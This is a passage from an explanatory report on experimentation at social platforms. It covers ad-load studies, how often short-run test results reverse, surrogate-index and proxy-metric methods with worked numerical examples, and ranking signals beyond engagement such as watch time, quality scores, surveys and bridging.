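The other experiment has run much longer. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random group of users (0.5% of the total in 2022) almost entirely free of ads from the day they joined. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared this group with ordinary users in 2022 and found that users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. They also offered 53,166 users in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user with ads wanted about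 $31 and the median user without ads about $32, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Several of these researchers worked for Meta. The survey also reached only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. The result is therefore weak evidence that ads do no harm, but the difference in time spent is consistent with the newer experiment.

Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in ads. It was about −0.07 both in the experiment that hid ads and at Pandora after 21 months. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report a similar size, 0.094, for the nine-year Facebook experiment. If a platform with an elasticity of −0.07 shows 10% more ads per hour, people use it 0.7% less but still see over 9% more ads in total. For that total to fall, the effect on use would have to be over ten times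 as large.

So a moderate increase in ads seems unlikely to reduce the number of ads a platform can sell, even after years. This is consistent with Google's findings because advertisers pay Google for clicks, so it earns nothing from an ad that people have learned to ignore, even if they search as often as before. An audio ad plays whether or not anyone listens closely. The estimates also can't be used to predict what will happen if a game company interrupts its players every minute, because even the Pandora listeners with the most ads heard only about five an hour.

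The kind of ad seems to matter more than the number. For another group in the 2026 experiment, the extension left the number of ads unchanged but replaced many of them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. This had no clear effect on how much people used Facebook over six weeks, but over 19 weeks they spent 13% less time on the site, or 1.7 minutes less a day. That average includes the first six weeks, so the decline in the later weeks must have been larger.

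Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that people gradually revised their opinion of Facebook as they saw more irrelevant ads. More than half of the participants were still active at the end, and dropout rates were similar across the compared groups, so dropouts probably don't explain the result. A company that stopped the experiment after six weeks would have concluded that poorly matched ads lost it clicks but not users.

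### What the base rates show

To find out how often reversals happen, researchers have to count them across a large set of experiments, including those with unremarkable results, because individual cases can't show the frequency. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports such a count for 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms.

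They used the first 14 days of data on a metric to predict each version's effect on that metric over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result. They classed each as significantly positive, significantly negative or neither, and the two classifications agreed about 95% of the time. No version that looked good enough to launch after 14 days turned out to be significantly harmful after 63.

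The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect after two months. Always predicting "no significant effect" would therefore have been right about 79% of the time. The two measurements also overlap, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

The paper's rounded figures don't quite fit together either. It reports no significant effect in 86.5% of cases after two weeks and 79% after two months. If both figures are right, the two-week and two-month results can have agreed in at most 92.5% of cases.

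Launch decisions changed more often than the headline figure suggests. If Netflix had launched every version with a significant positive result after two weeks, it would have launched 65% of the versions that had one after two months. Of the versions it launched, 79% would still have had a significant positive result after two months, and the other 21% would have had no clear effect. The usual mistakes would therefore have been missing a real improvement or launching a version with no clear benefit.

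Finding no harmful launches is reassuring but doesn't rule them out. About 150 versions had significant two-week results, in either direction. Even if all 150 had looked like improvements, the true rate of harmful launches could still be as high as about 2%.

Reversals also seem to be rare at Microsoft. Kohavi and colleagues report that the company couldn't find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This strict definition of a reversal would exclude, for example, a significant gain of 0.4% that turned into a loss of 0.1%, too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers at Google have also found that short-run and long-run effects usually at least have the same direction.

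### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

The workshop's participants think the public literature exaggerates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story than a test that turned out as expected. That is probably true, and the few published cases can't be used to estimate a rate. But companies also have reasons not to publish some reversals. The YouTube and notification cases are companies' accounts of their own good decisions, while the two-year decline among Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms appeared in a reporter's book.

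The base rates also come from long experiments, which aren't a random sample. Teams usually stop a test early if the results are very bad or very good, and they save long holdouts for changes they consider important. Reversals that begin with a loss are particularly hard to count, because if a team cancels a quality improvement after it loses engagement in the first two weeks, nobody sees the recovery that might have followed. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos is known as a reversal only because the company kept it in place despite the early loss.

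Two months may also be too short to reveal a reversal. The hypothetical change described earlier raised daily use by 0.4% at first and eventually lowered it by 0.6%, with a half-life of 30 days. If the half-life were 90 days instead, the average effect would be +0.35% over the first 14 days and +0.19% over the first 63. A comparison like the one at Netflix would count these two results as agreeing, although the effect would reach zero on day 66 and keep falling.

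Real effects can take more than a year to develop fully. The effect at Pandora took more than a year to level off. At Facebook, the effect of the notification filter had turned positive after a year, and the decline among users whose ranking had fewer quality terms appeared in results after two years. Of the reversals with known dates, only YouTube's is known to have happened within three months.

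The best explanation for the apparent conflict, though, is that most tests have little to do with quality. Workshop participants thought that reversals were concentrated in changes to content quality or relevance, in heavy monetisation and in pricing. Suppose a platform runs 1,000 tests a year, and 40 of them change how its ranking treats quality. If half of those 40 reverse and none of the others do, the overall rate is 2%. Most engineers at the company would never see a reversal and would be right to call them rare, but the team that works on clickbait would find that about half of its two-week results pointed in the wrong direction.

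These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real rate for tests of quality. We can't infer it from the Netflix study, because Netflix chooses what goes into its catalogue and so doesn't have spammers, ad farms or publishers who rewrite their headlines to suit the ranking. A low rate of reversals there is weak evidence about a feed that anyone can post to.

The workshop's judgement is still valuable because the participants have seen many experiments that outsiders haven't. But their experience comes largely from the same selected set of long tests, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. They ask companies to catalogue how the effects of both ordinary and major changes develop.

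Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, a page that promotes its testing software, reports cases where experiments that were each positive had a negative combined effect over several months, but it gives no figures. This could happen if one extra notification a day brings people back, so five teams each add one, and users turn them all off. Each team's test would be right about its own notification, but no team would have tested all five together.

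### Has low-quality content cost Meta anything?

Horwitz, whose book reported the late result of Facebook's quality experiment, has also argued that poor content hasn't hurt the company. In a September 2026 interview summarised in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026), Horwitz said that Meta had kept its users and its advertising business through a decade of misinformation, scandals about teenagers' safety and cheap AI video. Horwitz also cited an internal memo reporting that people distrusted the company but kept logging in.

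Meta's finances fit this description. Its quarterly ad revenue recently rose by 27% to $59.36 billion, but there is no otherwise identical company with better content to compare it with. If low-quality content reduced revenue by 0.5%, Meta would lose about $300 million a quarter, and growth of 27% would hide the loss.

Horwitz's claim is also compatible with the experiment in the book. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users, and that group eventually became less active. Everyone else kept the terms against clickbait and ad farms, so most of Meta's growth came from people whose feeds were still partly protected from the worst content.

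## Can a short test predict the long-run effect?

A platform that can't wait six months for a result can try to predict it from the first week or two of a test. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known method, which combines several early measurements into one prediction of a later outcome. Statisticians call the early measurements surrogates. The term comes from medicine, where a cancer trial may track tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

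### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the short test and records who got the change and what they did in the first week. The second is older, non-experimental data that covers both early and late behaviour.

Suppose a platform wants to know how extra notifications affect the number of days on which people use the app in the sixth month. In the old records, people who made one more visit in the first week had 1.5 more active days in the sixth month, on average, which gives this formula:

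predicted active days = 4 + 1.5 × visits in the first week

The platform then applies the formula to everyone in the test. People in the control group averaged 5.0 visits in the first week, so the formula predicts 11.5 active days for them. People who got extra notifications averaged 5.4 visits, so it predicts 12.1. The difference, 0.6 days, is the estimated long-run effect.

With several surrogates and a linear formula, the estimate is a weighted sum of the early effects:

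estimated long-run effect = γ₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + γ₂ × (effect on surrogate 2) + …

The old records supply the weights γ, and the test supplies the effects.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. They used data from three other places in California to learn how early employment and earnings related to employment over the whole nine years, then predicted the programme's effect in Riverside from its early results alone. The programme had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The index predicted 1.1 points from one quarter of data and 6.1 points from six quarters. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that it would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the actual effect.

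### What has to be true

W is 1 for people who get the change and 0 for the others. S is the early measurements, Y is the late outcome, and X is what the platform knew about a person beforehand. P shows whether a person comes from the test or the old records. S(1) and Y(1) are the values S and Y would take for a person with the change, and S(0) and Y(0) are the values without it. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The method depends on three main assumptions.

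| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) given X, in the test | Who gets the change has nothing to do with how people would behave with or without it |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the test | Among people with the same early behaviour, those with and without the change have the same late outcomes |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | The same early behaviour goes with the same late outcomes in the test and in the old records |

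Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is much harder to satisfy, because the change (W) must affect the late outcome (Y) only through the early measurements. The platform can't check this with its two datasets, because neither contains both W and Y.

A permanent change to a feed almost inevitably breaks the surrogacy assumption. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier work on surrogates studied the long-term effects of short-term treatments, such as job training. Unlike a training course, a new ranking formula keeps affecting people after the test ends, in ways that the first week's data can't capture.

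### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the platform keeps the notification test going and finds out what really happens in the sixth month.

| | Control group | Extra notifications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the first week | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
| Predicted active days in month six | 11.5 | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| Actual active days in month six | 11.5 | 11.2 | −0.3 |

The notifications increased early visits, and early visits were correlated with more use later, but the notifications reduced later use. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

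The prediction is too high by 0.9 days, for two reasons. Early and late visits are linked in the old records partly because people who have more free time or like the app more visit often in both periods. If an extra visit causes only 0.5 more active days, the 0.4 extra visits add 0.2 days instead of 0.6. The notifications also annoy people, some of whom eventually mute them or delete the app. If this reduces active days by 0.5, the total effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 days.

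Both errors violate surrogacy. If two people each made five visits in the first week but only one got extra notifications, that person is probably less keen on the app, because they needed more prompting to reach five visits. They are also more likely to get annoyed later. In this example, people who got extra notifications have 0.9 fewer active days than people in the control group with the same number of early visits.

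Athey and colleagues show that if the late outcome can take any value and the platform knows nothing about the size of the violation, the data can't rule out any long-run effect. If the platform assumes that the gap between people with equal early visits is at most one day in either direction, it can narrow the true effect in the example to between about −0.4 and +1.6 days.

Adding surrogates can help. Suppose the extra notifications raise the share of people who mute them in the first week from 5% to 15%, and that people who mute them have four fewer active days in the sixth month than others with the same number of visits. This lowers the prediction by 0.4, to +0.2 days. The sign is still wrong, but the platform is less likely to release the change for such a small predicted gain. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait adverts. Clicks may predict purchases well if the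 old data come from informative adverts, but clickbait brings clicks from people who don't want the product. Including the time people spend on the seller's site should reduce the error.

Researchers used Pandora's long ad experiment to check several methods that rely on ordinary usage data, including some with detailed controls. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these methods often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Workshop participants from several media companies doubted that anyone could fully separate the effect of early engagement from the traits of people who engage a lot.

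Other results are more encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after one month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the actual effect on 18-month revenue. Two organisations at the workshop also reported that their indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the true long-run outcomes. But most platforms have few long experiments to check against, so they could easily fail to notice that an index is wrong for some kinds of change.

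An index's estimate can also look more certain than it is. The index replaces each person's actual late outcome with a prediction that varies much less, which narrows the confidence interval, most of all when the surrogates explain little of the late outcome. The interval accounts for chance but not for a failure of surrogacy, so in the notification example a large enough test would give a narrow interval around +0.6.

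### Why the simplest prediction is hard to beat

An autosurrogate uses the short-run effect on a metric to predict the long-run effect on the same metric, sometimes after multiplying it by a conversion factor. Most workshop participants thought more elaborate indices seldom do much better. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with those based on two months in about 95% of cases, so a perfect index could have improved at most the other 5%.

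An autosurrogate is also easy to explain. If an index built from 40 signals falls by 0.2%, a manager will want to know why, and participants said people stop trusting an index if nobody can explain the change. However, participants mostly judged autosurrogates by whether they led to the right decision, which is a lower standard than whether they predicted the size of the effect.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests can make up for the improvements that short tests miss. Netflix's two-week results identified 65% of the versions that looked good after two months, so the company would need about 53% more tests to get the same gains. Shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. The argument assumes that the company has enough further ideas of the same quality and that testing them costs little.

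Participants also listed cases where autosurrogates work poorly. A one-week test has no obvious equivalent of monthly active users. Few people book a holiday in any given week, so a travel site may learn more from searches than from bookings. Short-run revenue is a poor guide when a company can raise it in ways that reduce engagement, and past patterns may not apply to a new product.

A conversion factor doesn't solve the problem of slow effects. In the earlier example of a change with no immediate effect that eventually lowers daily active users by 0.6%, a one-week test captures only about a thirteenth of the loss. Multiplying the result by 13 would also multiply the standard error by 13. In the earlier example with a million people in each group, the standard error would rise from 0.21% to 2.7%, which is far too large to detect a loss of 0.6%. A fixed positive factor also can't predict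 a sign reversal, because it never changes the sign of the early result.

### Learning from past experiments

A platform can avoid much of the confounding in ordinary usage data by learning from past experiments. Each experiment that ran long enough provides an early effect and a late effect. If changes that raised first-week visits by 1% have typically raised use in the sixth month by 0.3%, the platform can apply that ratio to the next test. Because the experiments assigned people at random, the early effects don't simply reflect who has more free time.

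A platform needs at least ten long experiments to estimate weights for ten surrogates, and in practice many more. The experiments also have to test the same kind of change as the one being predicted, since a ratio estimated from tests of notifications may be misleading for tests of ranking.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company. The method selects past experiments whose effects followed a similar path in the early days, and fits a formula to those alone. Here it used the effects on days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55, and typically based each prediction on about a quarter of the available results.

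Hartog and colleagues also found evidence against the assumptions of the surrogate index. If the assumptions held and the relations were linear, treatment effects should develop over time in the same way as the metrics themselves, but a statistical test clearly rejected this. In about 77% of some 1,000 comparisons, similar experiments followed different patterns from the rest, more often than chance would produce. Predicting effects directly from past effects was more accurate than predicting each group's outcome and taking the difference. However, the researchers had only daily averages, so they compared their method with simplified versions of the surrogate index, not the original, which uses data on individuals.

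### When noise looks like a relationship

Past experiments can also mislead because the treatment group will, by chance, contain slightly more or fewer keen users than the control group. If it contains more, both its early clicks and its later visits will be a little too high. Across many experiments, the measured effects on clicks and visits will therefore be correlated even if none of the changes did anything.

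*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) separates the two sources of the pattern:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with simulated data. The true effects on a proxy and on the long-run metric have a correlation of only 0.2, while the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects therefore have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/(1 + 2), or about 0.53, so the proxy looks far better than it is. The simulation exaggerates the problem, but in real experiments Tripuraneni and colleagues found many proxies whose sampling errors had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the long-run metric.

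*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the bias, because each new one brings the same kind of error. Larger experiments reduce the bias. With ten times as many people in each, the measured correlation in the example would fall to 0.28.

A platform can see the problem by running placebo tests on old data. It takes the users from a past experiment, ignores which version they had, and randomly relabels them as "treatment" and "control". It then calculates the differences between the two groups in early clicks and in later visits, and repeats this for hundreds of other experiments. The random relabelling removes any true effect, so any correlation between the two differences comes from sampling error. In the simulated example, the placebo results would have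 a correlation of 0.7, higher than the real results.

Splitting each experiment removes the bias. The platform randomly divides each experiment's users into halves A and B, each with its own treatment and control groups. It then compares the effect on clicks in half A with the effect on visits in half B. A surplus of keen users in half A doesn't affect who is in half B, so the sampling errors are unrelated, while the true effect is the same in both. The slope is the covariance of these two effects divided by the covariance of the effects on clicks in the two halves. In the example, this lowers the estimated slope from 0.53 to its true value of 0.2. However, each half has fewer users, so the estimated effects for any one experiment are less precise.

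One of several methods that Bibaut and colleagues study leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's outcome with the effect estimated from everyone else in the experiment. This wastes less data than splitting the experiment into halves.

### Sensitive metrics and metrics that matter

A platform has to choose between proxies that respond quickly and ones that agree more closely with its long-run goal. Tripuraneni and colleagues combine both properties in one measure, the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-run metric:

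proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. Signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments, and noise is the variance of the sampling error in one experiment, which shrinks as the experiment grows.

Clicks might have an r of 0.5 and return visits an r of 0.9, but return visits might be much noisier. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured effect on a proxy has the same sign as the true long-run effect with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, where quality is the correlation between those two effects.

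| People in each group | Proxy | r | Noise/signal | Quality | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Clicks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 1 million | Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 10 million | Clicks | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 10 million | Return visits | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 73% |

Clicks are the better guide in the smaller test and return visits in the larger one. No proxy is best for every experiment.

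Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 tests of a real recommender system. Their best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. By the formula above, a proxy with a quality of 0.30 gets the sign of the long-run effect right only about 60% of the time. That figure includes tests with tiny effects, where a wrong sign matters little. Still, much uncertainty remains even when a large company carefully optimises its proxy.

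Sometimes a test measures the outcome that the company cares about, but too imprecisely to show whether a new version improves it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes using a weighted average of the proxy and the "north star", the metric that best represents the company's goal. In 15 tests at Netflix, about 60% of the new versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had a statistically significant effect on plays, which are closer to what the company wants. The best average put all the weight on clicks in tests with fewer than about 2 million people in each group, 52% at 5 million, and about 10% at 25 million. In these large tests, splitting the experiments barely changed the estimated relation between clicks and plays, so correlated sampling error doesn't always matter much.

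A company that judged changes by clicks alone would be more likely to launch a useless one as its tests grew. Suppose a change gets more people to click on a film but not to watch it. A small test may not detect the extra clicks, in which case the company won't launch the change. A very large test will almost certainly detect them, and the company will launch it.

Netflix has also judged proxies by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 past tests to estimate how much the north-star metric would have risen if Netflix had launched whichever version a given proxy favoured in each test. Netflix adopted a new proxy as a result, and had calculated it for 257 tests by publication.

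### Estimating a user's remaining value

Even a correct prediction of the long-run effect on active users can miss the loss from people who leave. Simionato and colleagues, whose simulated ad raised clicks for a week but drove users away, developed a method to estimate both the effect and the loss. It relies on people entering a test on different days. Someone who enters on day 1 has had the change for a week by day 8, and someone who enters on day 4 has had it for a week by day 11. Each group of entrants, or cohort, therefore gives its own estimate of the effect after a week.

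The method averages these estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. If one cohort shows an effect of 0.4 with a variance of 1, and another shows 0.7 with a variance of 2, the first gets twice the weight. The average is 0.5 and has a variance of 0.67, lower than either cohort's. After doing this for every length of exposure, the researchers fit an exponential curve to the results. The level that the curve approaches is the estimated long-run effect.

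To estimate lifetime value, they fit separate curves for the number of clicks per active user, m(t), and the share of people who are still active, s(t):

change in remaining lifetime value = Σ [m₁(t)s₁(t) − m₀(t)s₀(t)]

The subscript 1 stands for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and the sum covers all future periods. Suppose people in the control group click on 10 ads a month and 95% of them stay each month. Their expected total is 10/0.05 = 200 clicks. People in the treatment group click on 12 ads in the first month and 10 in every later month, but only 94% stay each month. Their expected total is 2 + 10/0.06, or about 169 clicks. The short-run effect is +2 clicks, and the long-run effect on clicks among users who stay is zero, but the platform loses about 31 clicks per user in total.

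In 100 simulations, the confidence intervals for the effect of user learning were half as wide as with Google's method of comparing long-exposed and newly exposed users. The average error in the estimate of lifetime value was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for older methods that the researchers adapted to the task. The error in the estimate of the long-run effect fell only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

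These simulations favour the method because the invented effects followed the same kind of curve that the method fits, and real effects may not. As in the earlier example, a harmless novelty effect and a permanent loss can look almost identical for two weeks, and better averaging can't tell them apart before the difference appears. The simulations also gave people random entry dates. In a real test, people who first appear on day 10 tend to be occasional users, so cohorts may differ because of who is in them as well as how long they have had the change.

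### When teams aim at the surrogate

A surrogate may predict well until a company starts to judge its teams by it. One participant in the workshop gave an example. Suppose that, in past tests, changes that raised engagement on day 7 usually raised it on day 60 too. A team that has to increase the day-7 figure could send everyone a notification every seven days. The first would temporarily boost engagement on day 7, but day 60 wouldn't get the same boost because it falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63.

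In the past tests, people came back on day 7 because something had made the app more useful to them, and it was still useful on day 60. The notification brings people back without making the app more useful. The old correlation was real, but it came from tests of changes that nobody had designed to raise the day-7 figure. Goodhart warned that this kind of regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

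This can happen even if nobody cheats. If a team tries 20 notification schedules, none of which has any lasting effect, and releases the one with the highest predicted gain, it will tend to pick the schedule that most increases visits on day 7, where the prediction is most wrong. The more ideas a team tests against the same surrogate, the more chances it has to find one that raises only the surrogate.

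Athey and colleagues compare the problem to teaching to the test, and suggest that using several surrogates reduces it. For example, a weekly notification would raise a metric less if the metric also counted how long people stayed and how many muted their notifications. But a team can learn to raise several numbers too, and a complicated index makes it harder for managers to notice.

### What practitioners agree on

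Workshop participants broadly agreed that surrogates learned from experiments are better than those learned from ordinary usage data, if a platform has enough relevant long experiments. If it doesn't, they thought an autosurrogate or even a biased index could still help with decisions. They generally preferred simple surrogates, and thought staff could reasonably adjust a prediction when they know that a change differs from earlier ones. Most participants thought a surrogate works only for experiments of the same kind, but at least one believed that a broad metric could cover several kinds.

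They also agreed that a platform can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Even one can reveal a large error, although learning the surrogate's weights takes many more. Platforms usually stop a test early if the results look bad, so existing long experiments are a particularly poor guide to harmful changes. A surrogate may have correctly predicted 50 gains without ever being tested on a serious loss.

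*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google, recommends testing the whole decision process. The platform withholds from one group of users all the changes it launched based on a particular proxy. Suppose the proxy predicted that twelve launches would together raise daily use by 2%, but the other users turn out to be only 0.5% more active than this group. The platform then knows that the proxy overestimated the launches' combined effect. The comparison can't show which launches fell short, but it includes the effects of any gaming because it measures the long-run outcome itself.

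## What can a platform optimise instead?

A better forecast helps a platform choose between two versions of a feed, but the feed will still promote whatever its ranking score counts. To change what the score counts, engineers usually keep the predicted clicks and replies and add other terms. Jonathan Stray, who wrote the workshop report on ranking signals with Cunningham and colleagues, told Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that probably nobody has ranked by engagement alone since 2014 or 2015.

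### Watch time in place of clicks

Until March 2012, YouTube chose recommended videos by how many clicks they received. In YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), the company compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. It then began to rank by time watched. In its simplest form:

expected watch time = probability of a click × expected minutes watched after a click

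Suppose a video with a misleading thumbnail has a 10% chance of a click, but people who click leave after half a minute. An honest video has a 4% chance, and people who click watch for five minutes. The misleading video ranks first if the platform optimises clicks, but the honest one ranks first if it optimises expected watch time, because it averages 0.20 minutes each time it is shown, compared with 0.05 for the misleading one.

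After YouTube began to emphasise viewing time over clicks, views fell by almost 20% in a day and most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*. YouTube told creators in a 2012 post that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. YouTube's account is more credible because Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall from the lower number of views, although YouTube was defending its own decision. YouTube later said that retention also rose in the long run.

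Practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that actions that take more time, effort or intention tend to matter more for retention. For example, they would give more weight to a long comment than a short one, and a lot of weight to a bookmark.

Creators quickly tried to game the new metric by shortening their videos, so that viewers would finish a larger share, or lengthening them, to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would necessarily work, because it ranked videos by how much they added to the whole viewing session. But unwanted videos also lengthen sessions, as happens in the model of a user with two selves. In a later account of its recommendations, YouTube conceded that not all watch time is equal, and the engineer writing it gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

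### Quality scores

A platform can add a quality score to the ranking score as a weighted term, or use it as a multiplier that lowers a bad post's total. Some quality scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on raters' judgements, and some from simple rules. For example, Facebook has used the amount of organic traffic a website receives, presumably because a site that people reach only through Facebook is more likely to be an ad farm.

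YouTube asks human evaluators whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it requires and what reputation the speaker has. It then trains software to imitate their answers and score every video. For news and information, YouTube promotes "authoritative" videos, and it demotes "borderline" ones that come close to breaking its rules. After the demotion began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The demotion worked as designed, but that figure doesn't measure whether viewers were better off or more likely to return.

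The evidence on long-run use comes from Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms and from YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. YouTube says the demotion raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Most of the practitioners at Cunningham's workshop believed that many kinds of quality score increase retention. Engagement falls at first, but the loss may be modest, as it was in Moehring's simulated feeds that favoured credible publishers.

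Spammers can change their posts until a classifier no longer detects them, and a website's owner can buy visits to imitate organic traffic. The platform therefore has to keep paying people to label new examples.

### Surveys and models that predict the answers

With an item-level survey, a platform instead asks viewers about a particular item. YouTube invites some people to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most people never answer, YouTube trains a model to predict the rating each person would give, and checks its predictions against survey answers left out of the training.

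Survey answers are very sparse. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. That makes fewer than 100 answers per million views, whereas the platform knows the watch time for every view. To stop the behavioural data from swamping the answers, the engineers gave the survey its own small set of parameters within the ranking model. Kuaishou shows the survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it learns little about videos that people skip at once.

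In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers. Adding the answer to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video was worth people's time, or matched their interests, did not detectably improve it.

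A second model then predicts the probability p that a user would say they were likely to return, and adjusts the ranking score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, change nothing

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, for instance, a video with a p of 0.8 gains 0.05, one with a p of 0.3 loses 0.04, and one with a p of 0.1 loses 0.14. The platform makes no adjustment for videos with a p in the middle range because the model's predictions there are too uncertain.

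Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model that predicts whether a video matches someone's interests. The older rules were right for 48.3% of the videos they picked as matches. The new model was right for 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks were still wrong.

The wording of a survey also affects the answers. Practitioners found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Surveys are harder to game than likes because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so a group of activists can't all volunteer. Creators can still copy whatever features the prediction model associates with high ratings.

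### Approval from people who usually disagree

A platform can also take into account which users engage with a post. Suppose its users fall into two political groups of equal size. A divisive post would get a like from 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, while another post would get a like from 9% of each. An ordinary ranking puts the divisive post first because its average engagement is 11%, compared with 9% for the other. If the score multiplies the two groups' probabilities instead, the other post ranks first, with 0.0081 compared with 0.0040.

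A platform can favour content that appeals to people on both sides of a dispute, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write corrections to posts and the system favours those that both sides find helpful. Twitter's researchers found that such notes were rated more helpful and did more to correct false information. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments which appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be much better. These findings cover only notes and comments, and don't show whether people return more often to a feed ranked this way.

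Bridging may also give low scores to posts that matter only to a minority, even if everyone in that minority wants them. To game bridging, a campaign would need accounts that behave like its opponents long enough to pass as them, which takes more work than buying likes.

### User controls

Controls let people change what they see later. When someone taps "Show Less" on a reel, Meta temporarily lowers that reel's ranking score, according to Social Media Today. A platform can also use these taps to train a model that predicts dislikes, then give its predictions a negative weight in the score.

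According to Stray, only 1–2% of users use controls, although one platform increased participation as much as tenfold through prompts and better placement. Jannach (2022) points out in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* that elaborate controls also demand mental effort. Defaults matter more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

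The small X in the corner of a Facebook post works better than controls that are not always visible. When Facebook added predicted dislikes to its ranking, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. People can abuse controls by reporting or blocking posts to hurt opponents, so some platforms limit how much these reports and blocks affect ranking, or give less weight to those from users they don't trust.

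### Rewards for coming back

Pinterest has tried to reward return visits directly. Its users save images, called pins, to their profiles. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added a prediction that a user will save a pin and then go back to it, either the same day or by tapping on it within a week. They gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of a save.

Suppose a save has a weight of 1, and a save that the person later revisits adds another 1.27. A health guide has a 6% chance of being saved, and people go back to 5% of the guides they save. A make-up photo has a 5.5% chance of being saved, and people go back to 20% of those they save. The guide scores 0.060 + 1.27 × 0.003 = 0.064, and the photo scores 0.055 + 1.27 × 0.011 = 0.069, so the photo overtakes the guide. Something like this happened in the test. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture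 and entertainment, and did worst for finance, health and quotations. People may need a guide to managing a debt only once, so a metric based on revisits would give it a lower score even if it was useful.

The model also learns mainly from heavy users, who save the most. People who revisit pins sooner are more active over the next month, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active people may simply come back sooner. Creators could game the reward by leaving a step out of a recipe's preview, so that cooks have to open the recipe again.

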